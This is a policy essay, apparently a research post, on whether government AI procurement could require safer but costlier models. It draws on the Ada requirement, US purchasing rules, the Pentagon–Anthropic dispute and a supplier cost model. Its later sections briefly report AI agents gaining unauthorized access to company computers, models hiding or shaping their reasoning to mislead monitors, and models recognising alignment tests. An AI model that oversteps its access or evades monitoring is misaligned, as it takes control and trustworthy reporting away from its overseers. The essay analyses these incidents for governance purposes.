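Spending does not explain which requirements succeeded, since the department spent far more on Ada than on VHDL. Strict checking was not enough either, since evaluators examined C2 products closely without making them noticeably harder to attack. But checking probably matters more when a supplier gains little from complying, as with Ada and the attestations. The buyer's share is the hardest factor to judge because most of these cases lack good figures.

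The successes are also imperfect comparisons for a safety rule. The Pentagon wanted COBOL so it could move programs between computers, and VHDL so it could replace chips. Neither requirement was mainly meant to prevent failures. C2 and the attestations had aims closer to Ada's, but neither clearly made software safer.

Six cases can't establish which of these factors caused the results. All six are well known, and rules that worked quietly or disappeared without an argument are easier to miss. It is also easy to find a pattern by chance in so few cases. Leaving out C2, which had mixed results, there are two successes and three failures. Suppose ten factors have no effect, and a coin toss determines whether each is present in a given case. Each factor would have a 1 in 32 chance of being present in both successes and absent from all three failures. The chance that at least one of the ten would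 do so is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27 percent.

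## 2023 to 2026: what governments demand when they buy AI

In January 2026, the same month the White House made the secure-software form optional, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The term prevented suppliers from forbidding any lawful military use of their products, but it did not require them to make those products safer.

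Governments have written many other rules for buying AI since 2023. Most cover testing, security, data or paperwork, and several are optional or still in draft.

### The Pentagon's $200 million agreements

The leading AI companies mainly sell large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to develop "agentic" systems, which work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the announcement in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*.

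A ceiling is the most the department can spend under an agreement. The four companies would receive the full $800 million only if the department took up every option in their contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to its notice of the OpenAI award, the department committed about $2 million at signing, or 1 percent of that agreement's ceiling. Later orders may have added to this.

The best public account of the terms comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's agreement was for two years. Before signing it, the company spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance. Its model, Claude, had also received the government's highest security authorizations for unclassified cloud services. These checks assessed whether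 the company could protect government information. Separately, before the military used each new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud companies tested how it behaved.

Anthropic also built a separate version of Claude for national security customers, Claude Gov, which had fewer safeguards than the commercial version. The commercial version can detect some harmful requests as they arrive and intervene, whereas Claude Gov can only record a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. Government users had a practical reason to want fewer safeguards, because in 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

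### AI for a dollar

Civilian agencies got AI for almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced a series of promotional deals:

| Company | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic | $1 | One year |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months |

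If 100 agencies accepted OpenAI's offer, the company would collect $100. The companies presumably hoped that federal employees would get used to their products and that agencies would later pay the normal price. The deals covered versions of existing products, so agencies had no obvious opportunity to ask for a different design.

### The budget office's memos

The White House budget office sets the general rules for civilian agencies. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's guidance with two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Neither applies to national security systems, so they don't cover most of what the Pentagon buys for military operations.

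The stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. For example, an agency that wants a model to help decide who qualifies for disability benefits has to test the system in advance, assess its likely effects, monitor it in use, and have trained people oversee it. The contract has to require the supplier to provide whatever the agency needs to do this. But most of the duties fall on the agency, which could meet them by adding staff and tests without any change to the model.

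An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices for a particular system, but must report the waiver to the budget office. This official is much closer to the project than the officials who decided on Ada waivers were. The agency is supposed to stop using a high-impact system that neither follows the practices nor has a waiver.

M-25-22 also tells agencies to prefer American AI, avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission. It encourages agencies to use performance requirements in their contracts.

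A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI" and requires language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. These requirements concern how a model behaves, and suppliers can choose how to meet them. Agencies check compliance largely through documents, such as a description of the model and its training, a policy on acceptable use, and instructions for users. They also need a way to report bad answers. A supplier might have to retrain a model that gave slanted answers, but the memo does not require suppliers to accept a slower or less capable model.

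### The GSA's draft contract clause

In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause that would have added much stronger demands to its contracts. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) counted six core obligations, starting with a duty to disclose every AI system a contractor used in its work. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also called for "American AI Systems," defined as systems developed and produced in the United States.

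On 6 March, the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft clause that would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose." According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including a supplier's safety policies. A week earlier, the president had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over similar wording. The draft would have extended the Pentagon's position to many civilian purchases.

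Contractors objected to how much the clause covered. CGP (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, objected to a ban on AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. It wanted GSA to exempt incidental uses, such as AI features inside ordinary office software. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier followed the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model under a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

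GSA proposed a narrower version on 17 June. It focused on protecting government data that contractors process with language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the license for any lawful purpose. The new version would also let suppliers keep trade secrets out of their documentation, and would require GSA to give them written notice and a chance to fix a violation before canceling a contract for cause. GSA asked for another round of comments on the proposal.

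### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

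On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

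The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

The government argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that the department could call it in real time to request an exception to a restriction. That would be a problem during an attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

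Michael also made a technical argument, calling Claude a "black box" that Anthropic could disable or alter during a war. In court, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might secretly train its own moral judgments into a model before delivering it. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a company is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

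Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It also said its limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see the military's requests to Claude, change a model after delivery or shut it down. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

The black-box argument has some force, because nobody can fully predict how a large language model will respond. But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this way than other companies' models. The difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic. That loss of trust might justify choosing another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work.

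### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the designation under the first law, as well as Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

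On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. The majority thought it was reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

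Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors work on, but not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from Pentagon contractors' other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

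The government's lawyers had already described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, the lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and could even use it as a tool to write software for a national security system unless the department separately told them not to.

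The dispute shows how much pressure the government can put on a supplier, although in this case the Pentagon was trying to remove a safety restriction. Before the courts had settled the dispute, more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Other customers seem to have liked Anthropic's position. Quartz reported that downloads of Claude rose 51 percent on the weekend after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic more than doubled in the months after February, although the company was also releasing stronger models then. In its October IPO filing, Anthropic still warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political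 backlash' over AI safety*).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

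The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

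The accord is separate from the government's purchasing rules. It carries no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), so a company that failed to hire an auditor would not lose a federal contract under it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. It could do this by regulation or by refusing to buy from companies without an auditor.

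The accord improves on most purchasing rules by applying to the company's models in general, not only to the copies it sells to the government. An auditor could therefore find a dangerous weakness that affects every customer. But the agreement concerns how companies check their models, and does not commit them to a particular design or to giving up any capability for the sake of safety.

### Congress, California and the European Union

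Congress has concentrated on security. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys and write them into contracts. The standards are meant to address risks such as model theft and tampering with training data. The act also required the department to exclude AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and to develop a common method for assessing models.

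Better security can be expensive. It matters for safety because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But a company can guard a model more closely without changing how the model works.

California started earlier with a simpler demand. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare for generative AI in September 2023, and the state published purchasing guidelines in March 2024. Companies bidding for state contracts have to disclose whether their product includes generative AI, which they can do without changing the product. Officials have to assess the risks before they buy it. The disclosure helps an agency notice, for example, when an ordinary software update has added a chatbot.

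The European Union's model contract clauses cover the design of AI systems most extensively. A group of public buyers working with the European Commission published the first version in 2023 and an update in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Using them is voluntary for public bodies.

Under the full version, the supplier has to build a system that automatically records what it does and that people can effectively oversee. If a city bought a system to rank applicants for public housing, for example, the supplier would have to make it record each ranking and give staff a way to understand the result, override it and stop the system. These features cost money to build, and waiting for a person to check each ranking would slow the system.

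However, the supplier could add all of this around an existing language model, without needing the model's developer to train a different one. The clauses also largely follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a supplier may eventually have to meet them whether or not a city puts them in a contract.

### Whether any buyer requires a safer but costlier model

| Demand | What it concerns | Status |
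|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "any lawful use" term | Permitted use | Ordered for all of the department's AI contracts |
| Clearances and cloud authorizations | Security | Required for sensitive work |
| Budget office's April 2025 memos | Testing, disclosure and data use | In force for civilian agencies |
| Budget office's December 2025 memo | Disclosure and the content of answers | In force for language models |
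| GSA's June 2026 clause | Data security and disclosure | Proposed |
| Fiscal 2026 defense authorization act | Security and testing | Pentagon told to write the standards |
| White House Accord | Testing and company oversight | Voluntary, with no link to contracts |
| California's guidelines | Disclosure | In force for state purchases |
| EU model clauses | Design, testing, disclosure and security | Optional |

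None of these demands requires a developer to sacrifice speed, money or capability to build its underlying model in a safer way. For example, none requires a model to write out its reasoning before it acts. The EU clauses come closest, but they apply to the finished system.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, required them to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This can make a weapon slower than one that fires without waiting for anyone. But "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation, the deputy secretary of defense could waive some of the reviews the directive required, and it did not cover how AI companies train language models.

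Buyers may have had good reasons to avoid such requirements. AI models change so quickly that a rule about their internal design could be out of date before an agency awarded the contract. Researchers also disagree about which designs are safer. Testing and disclosure are easier to write into a contract, and they can still influence design indirectly if an agency refuses to buy models that test poorly.

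### How much of the companies' revenue comes from the government

The US government's total share of the AI companies' revenue is not public, but the Pentagon agreements give a rough idea of scale. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million allowed under its OpenAI contract in one year, that would be 0.4 percent of this revenue. When OpenAI won the contract in June 2025, its annualized revenue was about $10 billion, so the contract's ceiling was equal to 2 percent.

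Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $19 billion in early March 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation* reports that the company told the San Francisco court it expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts.

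| Government money | Company revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's $200 million ceiling, all in one year | $50 billion | 0.4% |
| About $2 million committed to OpenAI at signing | $50 billion | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's $200 million ceiling, spread over two years | $19 billion | 0.5% |
| $150 million a year that Anthropic expected to lose | $19 billion | 0.8% |
| Google's $200 million ceiling, all in one year | About $400 billion for its parent company in 2025 | 0.05% |

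These shares leave out other agencies and intelligence work. Anthropic's annualized revenue from the public sector quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. But it started from a small base. No single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research company Sacra. The government's total share could still be higher than that, since agencies may count as separate customers and often buy Claude through cloud companies or contractors.

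xAI is a special case because it now belongs to SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the Pentagon and NASA. The government's share of SpaceX's revenue is much larger than its purchases of xAI's model, Grok, would suggest.

The government's orders can also affect a company's sales outside the government. Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue if all the measures against it took effect, because defense contractors and other customers might leave too. Even $2 billion would be about 13 times the $150 million a year it expected to lose directly from the Pentagon.

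## Whether purchasing power could impose safer but costlier AI

If the Ada requirement failed because the Pentagon was too small a customer, a similar requirement for AI would probably fail too, since the government seems to provide only a small part of AI companies' revenue. But the Pentagon may have failed because it ran the requirement badly, and the requirement may have partly worked in weapons software, either of which would change what we should expect from an AI requirement.

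### Three readings of the Ada case

The evidence that the Pentagon was too small a customer comes mostly from the companies that made tools. The National Research Council put the market for Ada compilers and tools at about $200 million a year in 1996. Makers of databases and processors put C first because most of their customers used it, and Pentagon officials could not have changed that by checking waivers more carefully. If size was the main problem, the requirement was bound to weaken as the commercial market grew.

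The department's share of the software market explains less about why some weapons software wasn't written in Ada. Few other customers buy missile software, yet in 1994 a quarter of the department's mission-critical code in conventional languages was in C or C++. Commercial tools may have drawn some weapons contractors to C, but the department also rarely checked whether contractors had permission to use a language other than Ada.

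That supports the view that the department had enough influence and used it badly. It required Ada before most contractors could buy a good compiler, extended the rule to payroll software, and did little to managers who ignored it. It also held back the civilian market it hoped for by making Ada hard for outsiders to get. According to the National Research Council, Ada technology was once subject to export controls, and the tools the department paid for were meant for its own offices and contractors. The council also called the department's later plan to keep the rule without funding Ada "incompatible."

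A narrower rule with steady funding and real enforcement might have done much better, but this is untested because the department never tried such a rule. Enforcement would also have required software experts, and the department had been short of them since at least the 1980s.

The council judged the requirement beneficial for custom software with no commercial counterpart, such as weapons software, and often counterproductive where good commercial products existed. It put software in the first group if there was little commercial software or expertise to draw on and the software had to be more reliable or faster than commercial products could be.

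Several facts support this reading. By the mid-1990s Ada was the most common language in the department's mission-critical software, and many contractors had staff who knew both Ada and weapons. The evidence that Ada reduced defects was also strongest for weapons software. But some contractors would have chosen Ada without the rule, as Boeing's suppliers did.

The council's reading fits the widest range of evidence, although explaining why so much weapons code was in other languages also requires bad management. Its implications for AI are mixed. The government is the dominant buyer of some products that use general-purpose language models, such as software that proposes military targets, but not of the models themselves. The companies that make those products often build them on the same models that they or others sell to everyone.

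### A supplier's choice

A simple model shows why the buyer's share matters so much. It is only an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a government will buy only AI with a certain safer design. A supplier earns G a year from the government and M from everyone else. If it puts the safer design into every product, it loses a share t of its other sales, because some customers switch to a faster or cheaper rival. It can instead build a separate version for the government at a cost of F a year. Assume the supplier makes the same profit margin on all sales.

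If the supplier refuses the government's condition, it loses G. If it changes every product, it keeps G but loses t × M. Changing every product is therefore better than refusing only if:

G > t × M

Suppose a supplier has $50 billion a year in other sales (M), about OpenAI's annualized revenue, the government would buy $0.5 billion (G), and the safer design would drive away 5 percent of other sales (t). If the supplier changed every product, it would gain $0.5 billion in sales and lose $2.5 billion, so it would do better to refuse. It would come out ahead only if the government bought more than $2.5 billion a year or the safer design drove away less than 1 percent of other sales.

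A separate version lets the supplier keep all its customers. At a 50 percent profit margin, the government's $0.5 billion yields $250 million in profit, so a separate version is worth building if it costs less than $250 million. It is also better than changing every product if it costs less than the profit the supplier would lose from other customers by doing so, or half of t × M.

| Other sales lost (t) | Change in profit from changing every product, compared with refusing | Best choice if a separate version costs $100 million | Best choice if a separate version costs $300 million |
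|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$225 million | Change every product | Change every product |
| 0.5% | +$125 million | Separate version | Change every product |
| 2% | −$250 million | Separate version | Refuse |
| 5% | −$1 billion | Separate version | Refuse |

With these numbers, the supplier changes every product only if few customers mind the safer design. It is less likely to do so if it can cheaply build a separate version for the government. A separate version might cost very little if the government wants only extra logs or a different filter. Anthropic has already built a separate version of Claude for national security work, though with fewer safeguards. A design that requires training a new model from scratch would cost far more, and the supplier would have to choose between changing every product and refusing the government's request.

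A separate version for the government would leave the product unchanged for about 99 percent of the supplier's sales. That may be enough if the government only wants to protect its own work. A safer model that helps the Treasury make payments is useful whatever models the banks use, but it would not protect the Treasury from someone else's unsafe model.

A condition on what the government buys also would not affect models that a company uses only internally, unless the contract explicitly covered internal use or the company changed how it built all its models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal AI agents worked for several days to gain unauthorized access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

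The share of customers a supplier would lose, t, also depends on its competitors. If every company adopted the safer design, customers who disliked it could not switch to a supplier without it, and t would fall. A regulation can achieve this, but under a purchasing condition a company that gives up government work can keep its faster product and take customers from those that comply. If customers wanted the safer design, t could be zero or negative, but suppliers would then have reason to adopt it without the government's help.

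Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports significant growth in federal AI contracts. But the companies' other sales have also been growing very quickly, and the model depends on the ratio of government purchases to those sales.

### What a buyer could check

The Pentagon could check whether a contractor had met the Ada requirement by compiling its code with a validated compiler. The result was clear, but it did not prove that the program was safe.

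No test can yet certify that an AI model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers and users intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers cannot yet guarantee alignment, and they cite recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

A buyer could ask for something more modest, such as a system that people can monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common method is to have a second AI model read the first one's actions and written reasoning and block anything suspicious. Taylor and colleagues tracked several properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

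Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to handle its payments, and wants to be able to catch the agent if it tries to send money to the wrong account. The agency could write this into a contract in several ways:

- **Require the agent to write out its reasoning before each payment.** An inspector can easily see whether there is any reasoning, but not whether it is what led to the payment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to.
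- **Require a monitor to catch 95 percent of improper payments in a test.** The result would depend on the choice of monitor and on which payments the testers tried. The agent might also behave differently during a test. In one evaluation by AISI, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.
- **Limit how well the model can solve problems without writing anything down.** Evaluators can measure this, and a model that has to write out its reasoning is easier to monitor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. A strict limit could therefore rule out the most capable models.

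The last requirement would carry a real safety tax, and it is the easiest of the three to check with a number. But OpenAI describes this measure as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, so a company could meet the limit and still sell an agent that misleads its monitor.

The closest equivalent to the Ada requirement might be a rule about a model's architecture, the internal structure that developers choose before training. OpenAI found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing out their steps. A buyer could refuse models with those changes, and an inspector with access to the model could confirm that they were absent. But developers could gain much of the same ability through better training. The rule could also stay in force after the research behind it became outdated, and exclude a design that later turned out to be safe.

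Agencies can still test what they buy. They can measure how often an agent makes a bad payment in realistic trials and choose the supplier whose agent does so least often. But a buyer today would have trouble writing a rule for monitorability as clear as "use a validated Ada compiler." AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't have a good understanding of how well they work.

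### Ready-made products from a few companies

The Ada requirement exempted finished commercial products. Agencies mostly buy AI in that form, so a rule with the same exemption would not cover most of the AI they buy.

AI also changes faster than Ada did. The department kept Ada 83 unchanged for years, and a weapon could use the same code for decades. AI companies release new models every few months. Anthropic's security clearance alone took 18 months, long enough for a company to replace its model several times. A safety test on one version is weak evidence about the next, so a contract would have to require new tests after every major update, and the government would need people to carry them out.

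In one way, a safety requirement for AI should be easier to impose than the Ada requirement was. The Ada requirement had to reach hundreds of projects, each with its own manager and programmers, but only a few companies make the leading AI models. The government could negotiate with each company directly and inspect a handful of models instead of thousands of programs. If a company changed its model, the change could reach every agency and contractor that used it.

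But a small number of suppliers can also bargain hard, so the buyer does not simply dictate its terms. GSA narrowed its draft AI clause after contractors objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA then set its contract language to take effect on 19 October, with changes that some industry groups had asked for. Such changes can be sensible corrections, since officials may misunderstand how companies build their products.

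The military can become dependent on a supplier too. According to a report Tillipman cites, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A buyer that dependent can't credibly threaten to drop a supplier immediately over a safety requirement.

Competition between suppliers helps a buyer get only the terms that at least one good supplier will accept. Hours after the Pentagon announced that it would blacklist Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Such competition makes it easy for the government to get safety restrictions removed. The government could also use it to get a safer design, but the winning company would have to bear the cost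 of that design, whereas dropping a restriction may cost a company very little.

### Influence beyond the contract

Governments can also put pressure on AI companies without buying from them. In January 2024 the Biden administration was about to use the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, lists other methods, including trade restrictions, immigration controls, research funding and government ownership of shares in private companies (quoted in Axios 2026, *AI policy's new power center*).

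The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much more a contract is worth to a supplier when losing it would also drive away other customers. Anthropic expected to lose $150 million a year in Pentagon business. In the supplier model, keeping that business would justify giving up at most 0.8 percent of the company's other sales. If contractors and other customers left too, bringing the loss to $2 billion, avoiding it would justify giving up as much as about 12 percent of the remaining $17 billion in sales.

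A government that made the same threat over an unsafe design could therefore have far more influence than its purchases suggest. The first of two problems with relying on this is legal. Most legal experts thought the law did not support Hegseth's demand that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and a judge later struck down the demand. But the appeals court that sided with the Pentagon based its opinion partly on how Anthropic might design the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

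Officials may also not want to use the pressure for safety. In the memo that introduced the "any lawful use" term, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Anthropic's refusal also shows that even a very large threat does not always work.

### The debate over procurement as governance

Well before the Anthropic dispute, some researchers proposed using government contracts to govern AI. When an agency uses an algorithm to make decisions, it may have to explain them to the public or a court, but the contractor may refuse to reveal how the algorithm works because it is a trade secret. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) argued in *Procurement as AI Governance* that agencies should settle what the contractor must disclose in the contract, before they buy. They also hoped that the practices suppliers adopted under these contracts would spread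 to the rest of the industry. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) likewise called for purchasing policies that support responsible uses of AI.

In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, makes the clearest case for changing the design itself. She argues that companies make the most important choices early, when they select training data, plan the software and decide how people will oversee it. These choices are expensive to reverse, so a government should state its demands before it awards a contract. A later weapons review can reject a system but may be unable to fix it.

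Allenhöfer would disqualify any product that could not comply with the laws of war and give bidders extra points for other qualities, such as how easily people can audit a system. Dave Wood applied the same principle as the extra points when he proposed a 20 percent advantage for Ada bids. A company with a safer but more expensive product could then still win, and the government would not have to find a single design that suited everyone. Officials would still have to decide how many points safety was worth and whether a bidder had earned them.

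Allenhöfer also answers Tillipman's objection that contracts bind only the companies that sign them. If several governments adopted similar criteria, suppliers might change their products worldwide, as companies have sometimes done in response to European Union rules (the "Brussels Effect"). In the supplier model with a 5 percent loss of customers, the governments would together have to buy more than $2.5 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the supplier's total sales. That seems achievable for a company that mainly makes weapons, but less so for one that sells chatbots and coding tools to everyone. Even then, the plan could fail if the supplier could cheaply make a separate version for governments.

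Tillipman also points out that contract disputes usually come after the harm. If the military uses a model in a way its supplier has forbidden, the supplier may wait months or years for a ruling, and the usual remedy is money. This is a serious weakness when the supplier is trying to set limits. It matters less when the government wants a safer product, because the government can test the product before accepting it, and can refuse to pay or cancel the contract. But it can act in time only if its tests find the problem.

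This leads to what I consider the most difficult objection. 

Many public buyers can't judge what they are buying. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes British policy for assuming that the public buyer is the stronger party and makes the rules. He argues that in practice buyers depend on standards that industry has written, while suppliers set the benchmarks in the contract and then assess themselves. Public buyers also have to control their own colleagues, who may want to use the product whatever its faults. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), based on interviews with US city employees, also reports problems in dealing with colleagues, suppliers and the public.

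The Pentagon may be losing some of its ability to check whether contractors meet its requirements. *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy relies on officials' judgment about waivers while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking its acquisition workforce. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* criticizes proposals in Congress to cut back the tests that show whether contractors' claims are true. Weak checking did much to undermine the Ada requirement, and it is much harder to check whether an AI model is safe than which language a program is written in.

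Sanchez-Graells would create an independent authority instead of leaving each agency to regulate through its own contracts. It could also make purchasing rules work better. One office similarly arranged the testing of Ada compilers, and every project could use the results. Governments could build on the work of AISI, which already tests some models before their release. A central authority would help with the shortage of experts, but it could test only what researchers know how to measure.

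Others doubt that contract terms would last. An article in Lawfare argues that if one company insists on limits, the government will buy from another, and that only legislation can survive a change of supplier or president. Congress could write a purchasing condition into permanent law, instead of the annual spending acts it used for Ada, but it would still apply only to companies that sell to the government. Allenhöfer agrees that regulation is essential. She sees purchasing as a way to act before binding rules exist, and later to add technical detail that general laws leave out.

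Another objection is that a slower or weaker model could put soldiers at a disadvantage, and for some tasks this is probably right. A system that has to stop an incoming missile may have no time to write out its reasoning. But a planner choosing a supply route can usually wait another minute, and an agent that nobody can check may fail in ways that do far more harm than the delay. A government could require the safer design only where a mistake would do more harm than a delay, much as the National Research Council wanted to limit the Ada requirement to warfighting software.

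### Paying for safety in advance

A government could offer to pay for safer products as well as refusing unsafe ones. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase or subsidize a product if anyone invents and produces it, and keeps its money if nobody does. In 2009, for example, five governments and the Gates Foundation backed such a commitment with $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries.

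A government might promise to spend $1 billion on the first AI model that passes a published monitoring test and does ordinary work nearly as well as the best rival. The promise would give companies a reason to start work before any agency was ready to place an order. The first Ada contractors, by contrast, had to pay much of the cost of switching and saw little of the benefit.

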